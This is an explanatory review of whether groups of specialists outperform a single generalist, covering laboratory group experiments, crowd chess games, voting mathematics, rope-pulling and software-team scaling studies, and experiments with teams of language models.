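# Collectives of specialists against a single general intelligence: evidence from groups, firms and machine learning

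## What is being compared, and what counts as winning

A collective is a set of people or systems whose separate work goes into one result, such as a surgical team, a jury, a car maker or a group of AI programs that exchange messages. Many collectives consist of specialists, each doing one narrow kind of task. The alternative is a generalist, a person or system that handles many kinds of task with one body of knowledge and can do the whole job alone. Psychologists have compared groups with individuals since the 1890s, economists study how firms divide up work, and engineers who build AI now face the same choice between one large model for everything and many narrower ones that cooperate.

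The question has two forms. The first is whether a group of specialists beats one generalist, and the second is whether a generalist that can call on specialists beats the same generalist alone. For example, a general chatbot may well get more sums right with a calculator program than without one. That would show that adding a specialist helps with sums, but not that a group of calculators could replace the chatbot.

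Whether something counts as a specialist depends on whether it is viewed from outside or inside. El-Mhamdi, Hoang and Tighanimine (2025), in *A case for specialisation in non-human entities*, call a system general if outside users can ask it to perform a large number of tasks. By that definition, a company that sells a single service is a specialist, however many accountants, salespeople and managers it employs. Viewed from inside, it is a collective. The same firm can therefore serve as an example of either, and a claim that specialists win means little unless it specifies whether the specialists are whole organisations or their members.

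Some writers expect collectives of specialists to outperform a single general system, or think collectives are the better thing to build. El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue for specialised AI on grounds that include robustness and security, and the engineer Eric Drexler has proposed building general intelligence out of many specialised services. Others expect the single general system to win. They think it benefits from learning from every kind of data, because what it learns for one task helps with the next, while dividing work among specialists takes time and loses information.

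Much of the recent evidence concerns language models, which are programs that have learned from a large body of text to predict what comes next and that write by making such predictions one after another. A token is the unit a model predicts, either a word or a piece of a word. Parameters are the numbers inside the model, often billions, that training adjusts and that hold what the model has learned. Training compute is the total amount of calculation used in training. An agent is a language model that works in a loop, often with tools such as a search engine, until it has finished a task.

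### Four yardsticks

Whether a collective does well depends on whether it is compared with its average member, its best member, a single system with the same total budget, or a single system of any size. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck (2012), in *Group Performance and Leadership*, use a hypothetical case to show that a group can outdo an individual and still disappoint. Individuals pull an average of 100 kg and groups of four pull 105 kg, but four people pulling separately would move 400 kg in total.

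Another invented case shows how much these comparisons can differ. Three language models sit the same exam of 100 questions. Alone they score 60, 64 and 71, an average of 65. When they discuss each question and vote, the trio scores 75, ten points above its average member and four above its best. But each model wrote 1,000 tokens per question, so the trio used 3,000. If the best member gets all 3,000 tokens to reason for longer and check its own work, it scores 79. On a matched budget, then, the trio loses by four points. A much larger model, which costs more than all three together, scores 88. All of these results are correct, and a report that "the team beat its best member" would be true even if it left out the rest. A reader could not work out the 79 from the other scores, so the experimenter has to run the single system on the larger budget.

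Each comparison suits a different decision. If a collective beats its average member, which organisational psychologists call weak synergy, it is a better bet than a member picked at random. Strong synergy, where a team at least matches its best member, matters to anyone who knows who that member is and could simply ask them. Comparison at a matched budget matters to whoever pays. Comparison with a single system of any size concerns what is possible at all. People and machines differ here, because an employer who wants ten times the work cannot hire one person ten times as large, whereas a developer of language models can often train or rent a bigger model.

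The choice of yardstick can reverse the conclusion of an entire literature. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments in which people worked with an AI system. Against people working alone, the pairs did better by 0.64 standard deviations. Against whichever of the two was better alone, they did worse by 0.23. One of the studies they discuss had people classify items with and without advice from an AI that was right 73% of the time:

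| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the pair beat the human alone and the average of its two members, but the AI alone did better than the pair. On birds, the pair beat both the human and the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust the machine. However, the average loss may not be inherent to such pairs. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same set of studies, found that few of them gave participants much chance to learn, for instance by telling them how their decisions had turned out. There was tentative evidence of higher gains in the studies that did.

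Some comparisons also use a standard that no actual competitor meets. In *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) let four different language models discuss exam questions freely and then vote. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the members averaged 67.3%, the team scored 76% and the best member alone scored 78%. At least one member had the right answer on 88.8% of the questions, which is what the team would have scored if it had always known whom to believe. The paper's headline losses, from 6.3% to 41.1% across five benchmarks (standard question sets), are relative to this kind of ceiling. They are useful for measuring how much of the team's knowledge was wasted, not how much a user would lose by choosing the team over the best single model. Against that model, the team fell short by 10.5 points on a set of mathematics problems and by two points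 or less on the other four benchmarks, which is too little to draw conclusions from with 100 questions in each. These teams showed weak synergy but no strong synergy.

A fair comparison also has to define its budget. Teams of agents usually produce more text than one agent does, so a team's higher score may come from the extra computation rather than teamwork. To rule this out, Tran and Kiela (2026) held constant the number of "thinking tokens" in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, one of several matched-budget experiments. Thinking tokens are those used for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. This measure is reasonable, but it leaves out reading, and five agents that all read the question and one another's messages read much more than one agent does. A budget in money would count this extra reading against the team, whereas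 a budget in hours would favour the team because its members can work at the same time. The choice of resource therefore affects the comparison, and a win on a matched budget applies only to the resource that was matched.

### Cancelling errors and dividing labour

A collective can gain in two ways. If its members all do the same task, their mistakes may cancel. When some guess too high and others too low, the average can be closer to the truth than most of the guesses. If the members do different tasks, their mistakes don't cancel, and the gain comes from each doing what it does best or from working in parallel. The psychologist Ivan Steiner made a similar distinction in 1972. As Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck explain his terms, a divisible task allows a group to give its members different subtasks, while a unitary task requires them all to do the same one.

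Engineers have long built both "ensemble" and "modular" systems. Sharkey (1999), in *Combining Artificial Neural Nets*, gathered work on both as alternatives to the "monolithic" network that does everything itself. In an ensemble, several models answer the same question and the system votes on or averages their answers, while in a modular system each network does a different part of the job. Teams of language models often combine the two approaches. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) lists benefits of both. Agents can catch errors by pooling several lines of reasoning and checking one another's work, and they can divide labour by splitting up a long task's material. The same paper describes the evidence for such teams over single agents as mixed and highly dependent on the task.

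A group's best possible result also depends on how its members' contributions combine. Schulz-Hardt and Brodbeck define a group's potential as the result its members would have reached by working independently and then combining their contributions in the best possible way. When members pull a weight together, the potential is the sum of what each can pull. For a roped party on a mountain, it is the pace of the slowest climber, so larger parties are slower on average. For a problem that only one member needs to solve, it is the performance of the best member. If each person independently has a 50% chance of solving such a problem, the chance that at least one succeeds is 75% for two people and 87.5% for three. Adding a twenty-first person raises the chance by less than one in a million. A group can match these figures only if it recognises the right answer when somebody proposes it, and real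 groups often don't.

Dividing labour creates a coordination cost, which is the time and messages that go into working together instead of into the task, plus the information lost in the process. This cost is almost zero for a group that only averages independent guesses, but large for a group that designs an aircraft.

### How output grows with numbers

When output can be counted, in kilograms or patents for example, the scaling exponent summarises how much a collective gains from growing. It is the exponent b in the formula output = a × N^b, where N is the number of members and a is what one member produces alone. If b is exactly 1, ten members produce ten times as much as one. If b is below 1, growth is sublinear. At b = 0.8, ten members produce 6.3 times as much as one, and a hundred produce about 40 times as much, so output per member falls to 63% of a lone worker's output in the group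 of ten and 40% in the group of a hundred. If b is above 1, growth is superlinear. At b = 1.15, ten members produce about 14 times as much as one. The weight-pullers who went from 100 to 105 kg when their number rose from one to four have an exponent of about 0.035.

The exponent compares a collective with a smaller version of itself. Whether the collective beats a single system on the same budget also depends on how much the single system gains from the same budget increase. In the example of ten members producing 6.3 times as much as one, if both sides start from the same level, the collective is ahead if a single system with ten times the budget produces five times as much as before, but behind if it produces eight times as much. The formula also suits quantities better than test scores, which stop at 100%.

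### The floor that shared errors set

When members all estimate the same thing, there is an exact expression for how much averaging helps. Let each of N estimates be equally good, with an error whose variance (the average squared distance from its mean) is σ². Let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two members: 0 if they err independently, 1 if they always err together. *Hear Both Sides* (2026), a paper on debate between language models, sets out the derivation. The variance of the average is the sum of all the variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances, each equal to σ², and N(N − 1) covariances, each equal to ρσ². Adding them up and dividing gives

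variance of the average = ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N

Only the second term contains N. As the group grows, that term shrinks towards nothing and ρσ² stays where it was.

If σ² = 1 and ρ = 0.3, the variance of the group's average is 1 with one member, 0.65 with two, 0.37 with ten and 0.307 with a hundred. It never falls below 0.30, however many members are added. If the errors were independent, ten members would reach 0.10. Ten members with this correlation are therefore equivalent to 2.7 independent ones, and infinitely many are equivalent to 3.3. In *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, Clemen and Winkler (1985) proved more generally that a set of dependent sources, such as forecasters, is equivalent to a smaller number of independent ones.

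According to the formula, a collective can lower the floor by finding better members, which reduces σ², or members who err differently, which reduces ρ. The textbook chapter *Random Forests* describes a method that reduces ρ. It averages many decision trees (simple models that sort cases by a series of yes-or-no questions) and builds each tree with questions picked from a random selection, so that the trees resemble one another less. The chapter also warns that if the members all tend to err in the same direction, averaging does not correct the error.

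Language models tend to make similar errors. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) measures ρ for questions with right and wrong answers by scoring each agent +1 or −1 on each task and correlating the scores of pairs of agents across tasks. It notes that agents running on the same model with the same prompt often share systematic errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) measured the effect of shared errors using 2.51 million answers from 15 models to estimation questions, such as how many piano tuners work in a city. Using a team of thirty copies of one model instead of a single copy reduced error by a median of 1.7%. If the answers had been independent and unbiased on every question, the reduction would have been 74 to 79%.

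Fortuna and Bertalanič's ρ, which has a median of 0.906, is the share of the error variance, over the whole set of questions, that comes from error common to every copy of a model. When one model is asked the same question thirty times, its answers scatter around its own typical answer, which may be a hundred times too high. Averaging removes the scatter, which is independent from one copy to the next, but not the distance between the typical answer and the truth, which is the same for every copy. The thirty copies were wrong about the same questions in the same direction without influencing one another. Different models also shared errors in this way, to a lesser degree.

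Mixing models therefore helped somewhat more. Teams of five different models of similar accuracy had 6.6% less error than those models' own single-model teams. But no mixture improved on the most accurate model, because the formula's assumption that all members are equally good did not hold. Adding a weaker model adds its errors as well as its independence. The models were small, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and larger ones may behave differently. The result also applies only to averaging guesses at the same number, not to groups that divide up the work, such as workers who each build a different part of a car.

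## Groups and crowds against their best member

Two large crowds have given the world's strongest chess player a hard game, though almost all their members would have lost quickly alone. In 1999 the world champion Garry Kasparov played one internet game against the World Team, which anyone could join, and won after four months and 62 moves. In 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world number one, played a similar game against more than 143,000 people on the website Chess.com, which ended in a draw after several weeks.

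In the 1999 game, each side had about a day for each move. Kasparov's move appeared at three in the afternoon with recommendations from four young coaches, including 15-year-old Irina Krush. Members voted by email until nine the next morning, and the move with the most votes was played (Krush and Regan, 1999, *The Greatest Game in the History of Chess*). About 5,000 people voted. *The Kasparov-World Match* (Marko and Haworth, 1999) estimates that 90 to 95% of them saw only the coaches' moves. The rest used a bulletin board, where 10 to 20 people became regular analysts.

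Krush connected the two groups by collecting ideas from the board and from grandmasters (holders of the highest title in chess) in a public analysis tree, a branching record of possible moves, replies and refutations. Nielsen argues in *Kasparov versus the World* that the tree spared people from analysing moves that others had already shown to be bad, and gave voters something to consult. On move 10 Krush proposed a new idea that Kasparov called "a great move". From then until move 50, the World Team played her recommendation every time, even when the other three coaches disagreed.

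Both the voting and the analysis failed late in the game. On move 51 an inferior move narrowly won the vote, amid claims of ballot stuffing that Microsoft, the host, denied. Krush recommended the 54th move, which in theory lost the game, while another coach had suggested one that would have drawn. On move 58 an email problem delayed her advice to the site, and the voters chose a move that the board's analysts already knew was losing.

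Nielsen concludes that the World Team played better than any of its members could have. A chess player who commented on his essay disagreed, arguing that a few strong analysts did the work and the crowd followed them. He added that a day per move takes away much of Kasparov's usual advantage, since everyone can consult books and try moves on a board. We can't tell from the match who is right, because none of the team's best players faced Kasparov alone at the same pace. One of Krush's correspondents, Alexander Khalifman, won a world championship while the game was going on. The World Team also spent far more hours on the game than Kasparov did, but he had advisers and a computer too, and could read much of his opponents' discussion.

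Carlsen's opponents also voted on every move, with five coaches to advise them. The pieces behind the pawns started in random positions, which made memorised openings less useful. TarjeiJS reports in *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players* that the team cast 508,000 votes over 32 moves, or about 16,000 per move, so only about one member in nine voted on a typical move. On move five, 35% of voters chose a move that would have given away a piece, and it lost by just 700 votes. One coach said the team later became more organised and tried to identify in advance the moves that could lose the game.

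Other crowds have done worse, so a large number of voters is evidently not enough to match a top player. Paul reports in *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player* that former world champion Viswanathan Anand beat about 70,000 people in 2024 and that Carlsen beat a Norwegian crowd in 2014. Before Kasparov's match, Anatoly Karpov had crushed a World Team that, according to Nielsen, was much less well coordinated.

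### What a majority vote can do

In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out when a vote should improve on a single judgement. If a question has two possible answers, and voters err independently and all have the same chance above 50% of being right, then a majority is more likely to be right than any one voter. The majority's chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

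Take five voters who are each right 60% of the time. The majority is right if three, four or five of them are:

- exactly three: 10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² = 0.346
- exactly four: 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 = 0.259
- all five: 0.6⁵ = 0.078

The sum is 68.3%. With 101 such voters it would be about 98%.

All five voters in this example are equally good, so a group that beats its average member also beats its best one. If one of them is right 80% of the time and the others stay at 60%, the majority is right 75.2% of the time, and the group would do better to let its best member decide. This happens because a simple majority gives the best member only one vote in five, regardless of skill. The vote beats the best member only if that member is right less than about 73% of the time.

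Independence is the assumption that fails most often in practice, because voters, like language models, tend to make the same mistakes. Careless votes do little harm when they are scattered over the thirty or so moves available in a typical position, but in the vote on Carlsen's fifth move, more than a third of the voters made the same mistake.

This can make a large crowd worse than a small one. Suppose 60% of questions are easy, so that each voter is right 90% of the time, and 40% are deceptive, so that each voter is right only 40% of the time. Even if the voters never talk to one another, the results are as follows:

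| Voters | Right on easy questions | Right on deceptive questions | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 40% | 70% |
| 3 | 97% | 35% | 72% |
| 5 | 99% | 32% | 72% |
| 101 | 100% | 2% | 61% |

A small group gets nearly all the benefit on the easy questions, so adding more voters mainly makes the majority more likely to be wrong on the deceptive ones. Galesic, Barkoczi and Katsikopoulos reached a similar conclusion about committees in a 2018 article, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *What is optimal group size for solving hard problems?* (2018). They argue that smaller crowds can outperform both larger ones and individuals when expert groups face mostly easy tasks and a few on which most members are wrong, such as predicting an election with a surprising outcome.

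Shared information can also make large groups less accurate than small ones. *Decision accuracy in complex environments is often maximized by small group sizes* (2014) models groups whose members use several cues, some of them correlated across the group. In most of the simulated environments, accuracy peaked at a finite and often small group size. A large crowd almost always follows the shared cue, even when it is wrong, whereas in a small group other information sometimes decides the vote by chance.

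### Do different minds beat able ones?

The World Team's analysts searched for good moves, which is different from voting on them. Lu Hong and Scott Page modelled search in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). In their simulation, 2,000 random numbers between 0 and 100 are arranged in a circle, and the aim is to find a high one. Each solver has three step lengths between 1 and 12, for example 1, 5 and 9, and checks the numbers that many places ahead. If one is higher than its current number, the solver moves there and checks again. It stops when none of its steps leads to a higher number. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, until none of them can find a higher number.

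Hong and Page ranked the solvers by how well they did alone, then compared a team of the ten best with a team of ten picked at random. On average, the random team found higher numbers. The best solvers tended to have similar step lengths, so they got stuck in the same places. When a solver with steps of 1, 5 and 9 is stuck, a teammate with steps of 1, 5 and 11 can check only one new place, while a teammate with steps of 2, 7 and 12 can check three.

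They also proved a theorem, which rests on four main conditions:

- No solver ever moves to a worse answer.
- No solver finds the best answer from every starting point.
- From every answer except the best, at least one kind of solver can find something better.
- One kind of solver is better on average than all the others.

The proof assumes a very large pool of solvers drawn from a limited number of kinds, so each kind appears many times. The best solvers in the pool are then all copies of the best kind. Because they get stuck in the same places, a team of them does no better than one. A random team of the same size, if large enough, contains every kind of solver, so some member can always improve on the current answer until the team reaches the best one.

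In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson argued that the theorem is trivial, because its conclusion is close to a restatement of its assumptions, and that the simulation shows the benefit of randomness, not of diversity. Daniel Singer replied in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019) that random selection works in the simulation because it produces teams whose members search differently. His reply is convincing for the simulation, but it does not make the theorem evidence about real teams, because few employers have to choose between many copies of one expert and a team that includes every kind of thinker.

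The numbers in the simulation's circle are random, so doing well on one circle doesn't help a solver on the next, and its "ability" is unlike human expertise. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Patrick Grim and colleagues varied how random the numbers were. When neighbouring numbers were more alike, ability carried over better from one problem to another, and teams of the best solvers could come out ahead.

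Hong and Page also compare one team with another, which doesn't show how either would do against its best member working alone with the whole team's time. Their solvers never argue, because each recognises a higher number on sight and accepts it without effort. Experiments are more informative here, because real people have to persuade one another.

### Small groups in the laboratory

In *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), Patrick Laughlin and colleagues asked people to break a code in which ten letters stood for the ten digits. On each trial, the solvers proposed an equation in letters, such as A + B, and received the answer in letters. They then guessed part of the code and learned whether they were right. If the answer to A + B is CD, C must be 1, because two different digits never add up to more than 17. Once someone has made that inference,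 anyone in the group can check it.

The 760 students worked alone or in groups of two to five. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer trials than the best of the same number of individuals, and they proposed more complex equations. These three group sizes did not differ from one another. Pairs did no better than the best of two individuals, according to ScienceBlog's *Groups perform better than the best individuals at solving complex problems*. The comparison is demanding because both sides have the same number of people and the experimenters pick the best individual afterwards. However, it counts trials, and a group that discusses each trial at length may still use more working hours.

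A separate laboratory also found an advantage for three people over two. *When Three Heads Are Better Than Two* (Wiley and Jensen, 2006) found that groups of three beat the best individuals on puzzles in which letters stand for digits. But groups don't have such an advantage on every reasoning task. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* compared groups of four with sets of four separate individuals as they tried to discover a hidden rule. The groups matched the best individual at avoiding implausible hypotheses, but only the second best at finding correct ones. Evidence can rule out a bad hypothesis fairly easily, but a correct one may be hard to tell apart from others that also fit the evidence so far.

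How a group compares with its best member also depends on the difficulty of the task. In *Task complexity moderates group synergy*, Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues (2021) asked people to assign students to dormitory rooms while respecting various constraints and preferences. Adding students, rooms and constraints made the task more complex. *Empirica*, which describes the software behind the experiment, reports that participants did the task first alone and then in teams. Groups were as fast as the fastest individual and more efficient than the most efficient one on complex versions of the task, but not on simple versions.

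Efficiency here means solution quality per unit of elapsed time. If three people together take as long as the fastest of them would take alone, they use three times as many working hours. The result is therefore useful to a manager who needs a workable answer soon, and MIT Sloan quotes Almaatouq as recommending groups in that case. It does not show that a group gives the best value for its wages, or that its answer is better than the best one an individual finds.

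### Are some groups simply more intelligent?

Groups might also differ in a general ability to work together, whatever the task. Anita Woolley and colleagues proposed this in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups* (2010). They gave 699 people, in groups of two to five, tasks that included visual puzzles, brainstorming and negotiation. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and in the first of their two studies a single statistical factor accounted for about 43% of the differences in performance. The factor was only weakly related to members' average or highest intelligence, and more closely related to how well they read other people's emotions and how evenly they took turns speaking.

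If that is right, a group may gain less from adding the most intelligent person available than from choosing people who listen to one another. Marcus Credé and Garett Howardson disputed the evidence in 2017, after reanalysing data from several samples. They argued that a general factor explained little of the performance on many of the tasks. The same year, Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta reported three new studies in which members' own intelligence accounted for around 80% of the differences between groups. In 2021, Christoph Riedl, Woolley and colleagues pooled 22 studies with more than 1,300 groups. They found a robust common factor and concluded that how a group worked together predicted this factor better than its members' skill did.

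The pooled data make the factor hard to dismiss altogether, though researchers still dispute whether it is independent of individual intelligence. Either way, it compares groups only with other groups, so a group could score higher than all the others and still do worse than its own best member.

### Which tasks let a group pass its best member

In *The Task Space*, Hu, Whiting and colleagues (2026) ran a much wider experiment with 20 tasks, each at three levels of complexity. They assigned 1,231 people to work alone, in threes or in sixes. For a fair baseline, they formed imaginary groups as large as the real ones from people who had worked alone, then compared each real group with both a random member and the best member of an imaginary group of the same size.

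Real groups beat a random member on 19 of the 20 tasks. They beat the best member on only five, and in 26% of the combinations of task, complexity and group size. Groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. On room assignment, the task from the 2021 experiment, groups beat a random member but not the best one. Greater complexity helped small groups on that task, but on Whac-a-Mole, a game of quick reactions, groups did relatively worse as complexity rose.

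Hu and colleagues rated every task on 24 features, such as whether it has a correct answer and whether people can split it up. They built a statistical model from 15 tasks and used it to predict the results on the other five. Its predictions were better than those based on an established system of task types, which were no better than predictions that ignored the task. Five tasks make a small test, but using new tasks guards against explanations that only fit the tasks already seen.

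The best predictor of whether a group would beat its best member was whether the task had a correct answer that members could verify. Groups also had an advantage on creative tasks when the results could be checked objectively. They beat their best member at constructing words from a set of letters, where anyone can see that a word is valid, but not at writing advertisements. Groups had a further, smaller advantage on tasks that split easily into parts, and did worse when it was uncertain whether a solution was right. Hu said in Knowledge at Wharton's *When do teams outperform individuals* that people often send ambiguous problems to groups to get different perspectives, but that pooling those perspectives is inefficient and can lead to conflict.

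Groups need a way to check their members' ideas, and in the letters-to-numbers problems everyone could adopt one member's good idea as soon as the others had checked it. The World Team had a similar check for much of its game against Kasparov, when analysts could refute a bad move by posting the reply to it. Near the end, with seven pieces left on the board, the chess programs of the time gave poor advice and no complete table of such positions existed. The analysts could no longer show one another which moves were safe, and a move they recommended then lost the game.

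## How output grows with the number of people

Experiments on problem solving rarely use groups of more than six people. To study collectives of dozens, thousands or millions, researchers have mostly measured how total output rises with the number of people, counting things such as kilograms pulled, changes made to a program, sales or patents. They often estimate a scaling exponent, which is below 1 if output per person falls as the group grows and above 1 if it rises.

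### Pulling and shouting together

The earliest figures come from Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer who in the 1880s measured how well people could push or pull a load by various methods. He compared groups with individuals only as a side question. For decades psychologists knew his results through a 1927 German summary, and some thought he was a German who had never published. *Ringelmann rediscovered* (Kravitz and Martin, 1986) described his original article, published in 1913.

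*Many Hands Make Light the Work* (Latane, Williams and Harkins, 1979) reports from the German summary that one person pulled 63 kg on average, three people together 160 kg and eight people 248 kg. Pairs reached 93% of what their members could pull separately, trios 85% and groups of eight only 49%. The exponent is about 0.66 between one person and eight but about 0.9 between one person and two, so no single exponent fits the whole curve.

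The psychologist Ivan Steiner noticed that the total loss in these figures is proportional to the number of pairs in the group. Two people form one pair, three people form three and eight people form 28. The groups lost the equivalent of 0.14, 0.45 and 4.1 people's pull, which is about 0.15 per pair in each case. If this pattern held exactly, the eighth person would add nothing and a group of fifteen couldn't pull at all. However, the pattern rests on three numbers, and a later experiment did not confirm it.

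In *The Ringelmann Effect*, Ingham, Levinger and colleagues (1974) had 102 male students pull on a taut rope, with footrests to stop them slipping. Pairs pulled 91% as hard as their members' individual pulls combined, trios 82% and groups of six 78%. Adding people beyond the third made no statistically significant difference to the pull per person. From one person to six, total pull grew as the number of people to the power 0.86, an exponent much closer to 1 than Ringelmann's figures suggest.

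Ringelmann mainly blamed poor coordination, since people who pull at slightly different moments or angles waste some of their strength. But people may also try less hard in a group. To separate the two, Ingham and colleagues blindfolded 36 other students and placed assistants behind them who swayed the rope and made sounds of effort without pulling. Each student was pulling alone, so poor coordination could not reduce the force. Yet students who believed they had two partners pulled at 85% of their solo strength, and those who believed they had five pulled at 86%.

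Latane and colleagues concluded that reduced effort caused virtually all the loss in rope pulling. That is about right for groups of three. In groups of six, real teams lost 22% and imaginary teams 14%, which suggests that poor coordination caused roughly a third of the loss, although the two figures come from different students.

Latane and colleagues then asked students to shout as loudly as they could. The students wore blindfolds and headphones that played a recording of people shouting, so they could not tell whether anyone had joined in. Each shouted alone, in real groups and in groups that existed only in the instructions:

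| Number of people | Sound pressure per person, real group | Sound pressure per person, imagined group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 66% | 82% |
| 6 | 36% | 74% |

Real groups of six lost 64 points, 26 from reduced effort and 38 from coordination. Latane and colleagues describe this split as about half and half. Some of the coordination loss occurs because sound waves from different people partly cancel, which has no equivalent in most kinds of work. Reduced effort, which they named social loafing, is more general. For the imagined groups, they fitted an exponent of −0.14 for output per person, so total output grows as the number of people to the power 0.86 even without coordination loss.

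One of their explanations was that nobody could tell how loudly each member of a group had shouted. A person who tries harder in a group of six does all the extra work but gets perhaps a sixth of the credit. If this explanation is right, the loss depends on how the group measures and rewards its members' work, and a larger group could avoid much of it by tracking each person's contribution. These experiments also leave out any gain from specialists, since everyone pulling a rope does the same job.

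### How many conversations a software team needs

Most work needs more coordination than pulling a rope together. In software, the best-known claim about team size is Brooks's law, from Frederick Brooks's 1975 book *The Mythical Man-Month*: "adding manpower to a late software project makes it later". Brooks's reasons, as summarised in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann* (Scholtes, Mavrodiev and Schweitzer, 2015), are that new developers need time to become productive and that the number of possible communication channels grows with the square of the team's size.

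A team of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible links between pairs. Five people have 10 and fifty have 1,225, so a team ten times as large has more than 120 times as many links.

Suppose every pair of people in a team has to talk for an hour in each 40-hour week. In a team of five, each member spends four hours talking and 36 working, so the team gets 180 hours of work done. In a team of twenty, each member talks for 19 hours and works for 21, for a total of 420 hours of work. No team can do more under this rule, and in a team of 41 nobody has any time left to work.

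Real teams avoid this because most members do not need to talk to most others. If fifty people divide into ten teams of five, and one representative from each team talks to the other representatives, there are 100 links within teams and 45 between them, or 145 instead of 1,225. Brooks favoured "surgical teams", in which a few highly specialised developers make most of the changes and the others support them. The quadratic count is therefore an upper limit on the number of links, and how close a team comes to it depends on how well its work divides.

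Most studies of commercial software find that larger teams are less productive per person. Scholtes and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 4,000 industrial projects in which doubling the team did not halve the time required, and another of 99 projects at the European Space Agency in which productivity fell as teams grew. They also cite some maintenance projects that were exceptions and gained from size, perhaps because their staff could handle requests in batches.

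### The dispute over open-source projects

Anyone may read the code of open-source software and propose changes to it. Open-source projects publicly record every commit, which is a set of changes that a developer submits. Two research teams, both with members at ETH Zurich, used these records to measure how output grows with the number of developers and reached opposite conclusions.

Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum*, analysed 164 projects with between 5 and 1,678 contributors. They divided each project's history into five-day periods and compared the number of commits in each period with the number of developers who made them. On average, commits grew as the number of active developers raised to the power of about 4/3, so doubling the number of developers multiplied commits by about 2.5. The effect was strongest in small projects and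 weakened above 30 to 40 developers.

They offered two explanations. One is that developers prompt one another to work, for example when a commit contains a bug that somebody else then fixes. The other, which doesn't require interaction, is that a larger group is more likely to include someone exceptionally productive, since a few people do most of the work in open-source projects.

To see how this can produce superlinear growth, suppose the share of developers who make more than r commits is proportional to 1/r^μ. Among c developers, the most productive one typically makes a number of commits proportional to c^(1/μ), because about one developer in c exceeds that level. If μ is below 1, the top contributors account for so much of the total that the group's output also grows in proportion to c^(1/μ). With μ = 0.75, output grows as c^(4/3). Larger groups produce more per person because they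 are more likely to include an extremely productive developer, even though joining a larger group makes nobody more productive.

This second explanation does not fit the paper's main example very well. For the Apache web server, the measured μ of 0.92 implies an exponent of about 1.09, but the measured exponent was 1.5. Across all the projects, Sornette and colleagues found only limited support for the idea that a project's exponent is clearly related to how contributions are distributed among its developers.

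Scholtes and colleagues studied 58 projects with more than 580,000 commits and found that output per developer fell as teams grew. *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, a reply by two of their opponents, Maillart and Sornette (2016), gives the results in more detail. The amount of code changed per team member scaled with team size to the power −0.86, so the team's total output scaled with team size to the power 0.14. A team ten times as large therefore changed only about 38% more code. Team size explained just a quarter of the variation, so this relationship is a poor guide to any particular team.

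The two studies measured almost everything differently:

| | Sornette and colleagues | Scholtes and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 164, most with fewer than 50 contributors | 58, all with more than 50 |
| Members of the team | Developers who made a commit in the same five days | Developers who made a commit in the past 295 days |
| Output | Commits in five days | Characters changed in seven days |
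| Exponent | Average over 250-day periods | One for the project's whole history |

The definition of a team matters most when many people contribute only occasionally. Suppose one project has ten full-time developers and another has a hundred volunteers who each work one week in ten. In a typical week, ten people work on each project, and both teams get the same amount done. The five-day definition therefore counts the teams as equally large and equally productive, while the 295-day definition counts the second as ten times as large and a tenth as productive per member. The better definition depends on whether the question is about the people working at a given time or everyone who contributes to the project.

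This can't be the whole explanation, because Scholtes and colleagues found that output per active developer also fell with team size. It fell more slowly, with exponents of −0.24 for commits and −0.36 for changed code.

They objected to counting commits at all, because a commit can be a single character or a whole library. Large teams may also split their work into smaller commits, which would make them look more productive than they are. They also argued that the total can't grow more slowly than the team, since every active developer makes at least one commit. Maillart and Sornette answered the last point with an example. If the most active developer makes 10 commits, the second 10/√2, the third 10/√3 and so on, five developers make 32 commits and 25 make 86. Everyone makes at least two commits, but the team of 25 has only 2.7 times the output of the team of five. Maillart and Sornette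 added that counting characters is also flawed, because a tiny change can close a serious security hole.

Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested whether the choice of projects or the choice of method caused the conflict. They applied each team's method to both sets of projects and counted how many scaled superlinearly:

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
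|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
| Sornette's, without its filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Sornette's method found superlinear growth in nearly every project that Scholtes and colleagues chose, while Scholtes's method found it in none. Gut and Goldman traced part of the difference to a flaw in each method. Sornette's dropped every 250-day period whose slope was not clearly different from zero, which removed many low exponents and raised the average. Scholtes's included each project's earliest days, when one or two people often upload code they wrote before the public record began, and this makes very small teams look extraordinarily productive. With both flaws corrected, the methods still disagreed about nearly half of all the projects.

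Neither method shows what would happen if a manager added developers. An upcoming release, for instance, may draw in more developers and make each work harder in the same week, so the larger team would seem to have made each developer more productive. Maillart and Sornette suggest that the ideal measure of input would be the time people spend on the project, but nobody records it.

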